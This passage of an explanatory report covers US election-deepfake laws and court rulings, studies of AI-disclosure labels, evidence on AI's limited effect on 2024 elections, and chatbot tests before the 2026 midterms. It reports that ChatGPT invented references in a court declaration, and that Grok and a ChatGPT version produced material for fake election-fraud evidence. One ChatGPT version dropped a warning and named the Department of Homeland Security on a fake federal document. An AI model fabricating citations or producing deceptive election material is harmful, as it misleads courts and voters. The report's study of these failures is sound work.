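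Mendez struck down a companion law, AB 2655, on different grounds. The law required large platforms to block or label deceptive election content. In August 2025 he ruled that, for X and the video site Rumble, it conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post. He did not rule on the free-speech claims. New Hampshire's law avoids the conflict with Section 230 by exempting platforms for content provided by others.

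A court also struck down Hawaii's law on First Amendment grounds. The state has since banned advertisements that use deepfakes of people without their consent, while California has turned to a general law on disclosing AI-generated images.

### The Minnesota cases

Minnesota's ban has survived so far, but no court has decided whether it is constitutional. Kohls and Mary Franson, a state legislator who had shared Musk's unlabelled post, challenged it in September 2024. One of the state's experts, Jeff Hancock, submitted a declaration about deepfakes that cited a non-existent article, and the state admitted that ChatGPT had invented the faulty references. On 10 January 2025, the district court threw out the declaration and refused a preliminary injunction against the ban.

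The Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, upheld that refusal on 9 February 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026) reproduces much of the opinion. The court held that Kohls lacked standing, the right to sue over a law that harms or threatens the plaintiff. His videos were labelled as parody, so a reasonable person would not take them for real, and they were therefore not deepfakes under the statute. He also argued that the law would discourage people from sharing his work, but users had reposted the Harris video more than 240,000 times and he offered no evidence of lost income.

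Franson did have standing, because she had shared the video without a label, but she had waited sixteen months to sue over a law she had voted for. She argued that the delay should be counted from the 2024 amendment, but the judges held that the amendment changed only the timing and penalties. The amendment also seems to have changed the required state of mind, from "reasonably should know" that the item is fake to "reckless disregard". That change would hardly have helped her, since it makes the law narrower.

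The ruling in effect exempts labelled parody, although Minnesota's legislators did not include that exemption in the law. People who repost a parody without its label remain at risk under the law.

X Corp. brought its own challenge in 2025. The court put X's constitutional claims on hold during the Kohls appeal but let its Section 230 claim proceed, according to internetcases' *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case* (2025). In December the court denied X an early ruling in its favor because the company had not shown that the law could harm it, according to Weld's *Judge Rejects X's Early Attempt To Block Minn. Deepfake Law* (2025). X then amended its complaint, and the state's attorney general, Keith Ellison, has asked the court to dismiss the new version, arguing that X still faces no credible threat of prosecution, according to Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks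 Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law*. The Eighth Circuit has refused to rehear the Kohls case, which is now on hold for possible coordination with X's.

### Do labels work?

Most states have preferred labels to bans, probably in part because labels restrict speech less. The best-known test of these labels in political ads comes from New York University's Center on Technology Policy, whose director, Scott Babwah Brennen, was one of the guests on Hendrix's podcast.

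Brennen described the experiment in Marketplace's *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024). Participants saw two ads for invented candidates for county commission. The ads carried Michigan's label, Florida's label or none, and the candidates appeared as Republicans, Democrats or neither. Participants rated how appealing and trustworthy the candidates were and how accurate the ad was, and said whether they would share, like or flag it. About 1,000 people took part, according to Engadget's *Viewers don't trust candidates who use generative AI in political ads*.

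The labels slightly lowered ratings of candidates who used AI, but only when participants rated nonpartisan candidates or those of their own party. Brennen suspects that participants already thought so little of the other party's candidates that their ratings could not fall further. As many as 37 percent of respondents did not recall seeing any language about AI.

In attack advertisements, a label hurt the attacking candidate but left the target's ratings unchanged. Labels may therefore discourage campaigns from using AI in attacks, but they do not repair the reputational damage to people shown in deepfakes that had worried legislators.

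The wording of the labels also affected how people interpreted them. Michigan's label, required only on deceptive uses of AI, mentions manipulation "by technical means" but does not name AI, and participants who saw it tended to suspect ordinary video editing. Florida's label, required for any use of generative AI, names the technology but does not mention manipulation. Participants were least supportive of requiring labels only on deceptive uses, the approach most states have taken.

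Labels may do even less to blunt a written argument. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) tested policy messages that moved readers' views by 9.74 percentage points on average. Some participants saw a label saying that an AI had written the message, some saw one saying that a human expert had, and others saw no label. Nearly all of those who saw a label believed it, but it did not significantly change their attitudes, how accurate they judged the message to be or their willingness to share it. However, a label on a fake video tells viewers that the event never happened, which is more important than who wrote a policy argument.

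Labels can also make people suspicious of honest material. A study by the political consultants' own foundation found that an AI disclaimer increased mistrust even when the ad contained no AI-generated content, Campaigns & Elections reported in *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds*. Consultants have an interest in avoiding disclaimers, but the result is consistent with the NYU findings. R Street worries instead that voters who get used to labels will trust whatever lacks one, including false claims the laws do not cover.

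## How much AI affected the 2024 elections

Before the 2024 elections, Věra Jourová of the European Commission likened AI disinformation to an "atomic bomb". By September 2024, AI disinformation had proved less common and less effective than most people expected, according to the Munich Security Conference's *AI-pocalypse*. Later studies mostly supported this conclusion, and none identified a 2024 result that AI had clearly changed. During the campaign, several contributors to Tech Policy Press had already argued that deepfakes were getting too much of the attention.

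### The argument in Tech Policy Press

Solaiman (2024), in *Five Myths About How AI Will Affect 2024 Elections*, argued in June that a fake needs an audience to do much harm. The New Hampshire robocall, for instance, required voters' phone numbers as well as a cloned voice. This is true, but Kramer had little trouble distributing the call because he hired a robocall company.

Solaiman is head of global policy at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for anyone to download. The article says such open models have not been shown to increase the risk to elections, and notes that the robocall's voice did not come from one. Hugging Face has an obvious interest in that conclusion, and a single case is weak evidence for it. Solaiman did take the wider danger seriously, and named false information about how to vote and the loss of trust in institutions as the main risks.

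In *Don’t Let Generative AI Distract Us from the Real Election Risks* (August 2024), Matt Motyl and Spencer Gurley applied the point about distribution to social media. They wrote that platforms' recommendation algorithms favour divisive and misleading posts, whether a person or a machine made them. They also pointed to the companies' layoffs of election-safety staff since 2020. The events that had most affected the campaign by then, such as the attempt to assassinate Trump and Biden's poor debate, were real.

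Motyl and Gurley also accepted that AI was causing "massive growth" in harmful content. If platforms moderate badly, more fakes will do more harm, so AI is part of the problem they describe. Their strongest point is about remedies. Safeguards in AI tools will achieve little if social media companies keep promoting whatever gets through. They gave no figures for how much harmful content the algorithms had spread in 2024.

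Dean Jackson, then a fellow at Tech Policy Press, and Zelly Martin of the University of Texas at Austin wrote *Forget Deepfakes* (2024). They suggested that AI might matter most as a way for campaigns to collect and summarise what voters say, which consultants call social listening. Their main example was Ashley, an AI caller that the candidate Shamaine Daniels used to phone voters. Ashley could ask open-ended questions, and software could condense the transcripts into a short list of findings. Daniels said a two-question poll had cost $15,000 in 2023 and that Ashley cost her campaign much less.

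The argument came out of interviews in the first months of 2024. *How Are Political Campaigners in the US Using Generative AI?* (Hendrix, 2024) lists the participants as eight Democratic and four Republican consultants, three vendors of political AI tools, one candidate, and five others, including experts on law and extremism. Interviews with 21 people can show what campaigns are trying, but not how common a practice is. The most enthusiastic claims also came from Ashley's vendor and one of its customers, Daniels.

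Jackson and Martin also had doubts. Consultants told them that existing social listening tools were often poor and that voters might treat AI callers as spam. The longest conversation held by Ashley, an AI caller, had lasted about three minutes. A follow-up by Jackson and Harper (2025), in *Promise and Peril*, still described 2024 as generative AI's "experimental debut" in American campaigns, which is consistent with some consultants' expectations of slow adoption.

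On 27 October, nine days before the US vote, Hendrix published the podcast with Woolley, Gorman and Brennen. It covered Brennen's work on labels and two international projects. *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Elections* (Trauthig and Woolley, 2024) had examined AI's role in the United States, Europe, India, Mexico and South Africa, and Gorman's team had been compiling a list of election deepfakes around the world.

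### Counting the fakes

*Spitting Images*, Gorman's list of deepfakes at the German Marshall Fund, starts on 1 September 2023, shortly before an election in Slovakia in which fake audio of a party leader spread widely. The list grew to 133 deepfakes, which were connected with more than a third of the elections held since that date. The team uses open sources and media coverage and accepts submissions from the public.

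Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, confirmed 16 viral fakes in the British general election of July 2024 and 11 in the French and European Parliament elections combined, according to the IET's *Researchers find no evidence that AI-generated content impacted recent European elections*. In May they had reported AI interference in 19 of the 112 national elections since January 2023, TechInformed noted. That is 17 percent, about half the German Marshall Fund's share, presumably in part because a deepfake can circulate during an election without amounting to interference.

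In *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute (RGE 11)*, Stockwell told a parliamentary committee in January 2025 that the institute had found "no conclusive evidence" that AI meaningfully affected election results in 2024. AI fakes were few compared with false statements by politicians and influencers, and the people who saw the fakes often already agreed with the message. The IET's article makes a stronger claim, that AI fakes "did not meaningfully impact" the results. The researchers had counted fakes and studied reactions to them, but had not measured their effect on votes.

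In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed every case of AI use in a database kept by the magazine WIRED and judged whether the people responsible meant to deceive. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. One Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a clone of it to talk to voters. Of 22 cases in which candidates or supporters used AI for campaigning, 19 seemed intended to improve the material rather than mislead anyone.

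The other 39 cases were deceptive, including four financial scams that used politicians' faces. Without the scams, 35 of 74 political cases were deceptive, slightly under half. Cases classed as not deceptive could still be harmful, such as chatbots that gave voters wrong answers.

Kapoor and Narayanan then estimated that each deceptive item could have been made without AI for no more than a few hundred dollars, for example by hiring a video editor or a voice actor. One video in the database had used a hired actor, and WIRED had listed it as AI by mistake. The estimates are good evidence that any single fake could have been made without AI. They are less informative about volume, since someone who wanted a thousand different fakes would have to pay for each one.

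Cheapfakes were far more common than AI-generated content. The News Literacy Project, which documented false claims about the US election, found them seven times as often, and in Bangladesh they outnumbered deepfakes by more than 20 to one. *Don't Panic (Yet)*, a review of research on AI and elections (Simon and Altay, 2025), gives similar figures: AI featured in about 6 percent of the News Literacy Project's examples, and Meta reported that it accounted for less than 1 percent of the fact-checked misinformation on its platforms during the 2024 elections.

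These percentages are based on the number of items, not how many people saw each one. The Harris parody that Musk shared would count once, however widely it spread. The figures also depend on what reporters and fact-checkers noticed. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that WIRED's list could be short because deepfakes were rare or because many were missing from it.

Private messages are the most obvious gap in the evidence, but one study from India did examine 2 million WhatsApp messages, of which 1,858 had gone viral. Fewer than two dozen of the viral messages, about 1 percent, contained AI-generated content, which is close to the shares on public platforms. This suggests that there weren't large numbers of viral AI fakes on WhatsApp in India, but it cannot rule out fakes aimed at small groups or a different pattern elsewhere.

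### From fakes to votes

None of these counts measures votes, so Simon and Altay used older research on persuasion to judge how many votes could have changed. AI makes misinformation cheaper to produce, but voters still have to notice it and find it convincing. They are already overwhelmed with campaign messages, most of which have very little effect. A meta-analysis of 40 field experiments estimated that campaign contact and advertising have, on average, no effect on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. In a later experiment, about 1.7 million persuadable voters saw an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months, with minimal effect.

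AI has had much larger effects in some experiments, such as those in which conversations with chatbots reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. Simon and Altay reply that the participants in such experiments were paid, and that getting voters into such conversations would be expensive for a campaign. This was a good answer for 2024, when only 7 percent of people used generative AI for political news and information, according to a survey they cite.

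The persuasion research is less relevant to lies about voting procedures. The New Hampshire robocall, for instance, could have kept Biden's supporters at home without changing anyone's opinion of him.

No one knows how much a deepfake affected Slovakia's 2023 election, the usual example of an election decided by one. Two days before the vote, an audio clip went viral that seemed to show the pro-European candidate engaged in electoral fraud, and the pro-Russian candidate won. Simon and Altay think distrust of institutions and existing sympathy for Russia probably explain both the result and the clip's popularity.

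They conclude that the evidence rules out "strong, measurable effects of AI on elections" but leaves room for subtler ones. If AI had swayed large numbers of voters, they argue, there would be traces such as unexplained gaps between polls and results. Such gaps could reveal a large shift, but polls are too imprecise to reveal a shift of less than a percentage point, which can decide a close race. The review also doesn't independently confirm the counts, because it uses the Turing Institute's figures and Kapoor and Narayanan's analysis as evidence.

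### Harm without a changed result

In August 2024, Trump falsely claimed that AI had been used to inflate the size of Harris's crowds. This was an attempt to exploit the liar's dividend, and a deepfake tracker would not count it because the crowds were real. Motyl and Gurley thought such accusations were perhaps more prominent in the campaign than actual AI deception. Kapoor and Narayanan also regard the liar's dividend as a real danger, but they left it out of their analysis of false content.

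It is unclear how much more effective AI makes the tactic. Simon and Altay cite limited evidence that the tactic can help politicians, but note that politicians denied embarrassing facts long before deepfakes existed and that their supporters were often willing to believe them. A rally is easy to verify because everyone in the crowd is a witness, so people who accepted Trump's claim probably did so because they trusted him. A secretly recorded conversation with no other witnesses would be a better test of whether AI makes denial easier.

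False accusations of AI use can also hurt people. During the British campaign, a rumour spread that a Reform UK candidate did not exist, because his profile picture looked AI-edited. Stockwell told the committee that the candidate was real and received online abuse. Stockwell also described deepfake pornography of female politicians, some of whom said it had made them feel sick. Such deepfakes may discourage women from standing for office, a harm to democracy that would not show up in a comparison of votes.

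There is less evidence about AI's effect on trust. The Brennan Center's *Gauging the AI Threat to Free and Fair Elections* accepts that the worst predictions for 2024 did not come true and that nobody has identified a measurable effect on results, but argues that AI fakes are eroding public trust over time. It gives no measurements of that erosion. A small German experiment provides some support for the idea. People who had seen deepfakes found all types of media less credible, even after the researchers told them that the content was fake.

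Even if trust has fallen, the fakes may not be the main cause. Solaiman, Stockwell, and Motyl and Gurley warned that exaggerated talk about AI could itself make people doubt elections. A voter who keeps hearing that nothing online can be believed may become suspicious without seeing a deepfake. To separate the two causes, researchers would have to compare people who saw the fakes with people who only heard the warnings.

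### Chatbots and the 2026 midterms

Lawrence Norden told Hendrix in an August 2026 interview that about half of Americans were using chatbots and a quarter used one every day. Because chatbots tend to agree with their users, Norden had feared that they would spread conspiracy theories about elections. He and six co-authors tested this for a Brennan Center brief, *Does AI Fight or Fuel Election Disinformation?* They posed as people who sympathised with false claims, such as that voting machines are rigged, and kept pressing when a chatbot disagreed, but every chatbot disputed every theory.

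The details were less reliable. Half of the answers contained an inaccuracy or a bad citation, and a third had a factual error. Many of the broken links led to government pages, which Norden said the Trump administration had taken down.

ISD, a research organisation that studies disinformation and extremism, tested models from six developers and got broadly similar results. In its *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), no model affirmed more than 4 percent of misleading claims, although Meta's Muse Spark gave ambiguous or hedging answers to 22 percent.

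Hendrix asked whether chatbots would cope as well with new falsehoods, which fewer sources have debunked. Norden replied that election conspiracy theories rarely change much. An experiment by NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, was also somewhat reassuring. It used 30 questions written for the test and based on Chinese, Iranian and Russian false narratives that first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026. The chatbots handled the questions well, but some search engines' AI summaries deserved more caution, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026).

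Chatbots' error rates on election questions vary greatly with the questions and the grading. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported that Forum AI found at least one factual error in nearly 36 percent of four chatbots' answers about elections. The nonprofit States United, which asked the kind of questions voters ask, found far fewer errors. In its 2025 tests, 6.9 percent of Google AI's answers and 8.2 percent of ChatGPT's contained errors, such as wrong candidates or polling places, CyberScoop reported. It found no errors in early 2026, according to CyberScoop, but that round covered only three of the original six states. States United's *AI and Elections* also found that the platforms did not consistently send voters to official sources.

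Norden's team asked chatbots to write a hundred prompts for fake evidence of election fraud. Most refused, but xAI's Grok wrote them, and every tool the team then tried produced at least some deceptive material. One version of ChatGPT would make a fake federal document only if it carried a warning and came from the "Department of Hypothetical Security". Another version removed the warning and changed the name to the Department of Homeland Security. The chatbots were also bad at recognising AI-generated images, including their own, although Gemini improved in August after it began to check the files' metadata.

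Political parties have used deepfakes openly. The Republicans' Senate campaign committee released a video in which James Talarico, the Democratic candidate in Texas, appears to read out his old social media posts. The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (2026) notes that the words "AI Generated" appear in tiny letters in a corner of the video. The posts were real, but Talarico never recorded himself reading them, so a fact-checker who checked only the text of the posts would find nothing false.

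The newer evidence gives little reason to revise the judgement on 2024, because it concerns later models and few people were asking chatbots about politics that year. It also predates the vote on 3 November 2026, and the chatbot tests assessed answers without measuring their effect on voters. But it weakens one reason for expecting AI's influence to stay small. Solaiman, like Simon and Altay, stressed how hard it is to get a fake in front of voters. A chatbot already has an audience, so if it starts giving false answers about an election, they will reach people without anyone having to distribute them.
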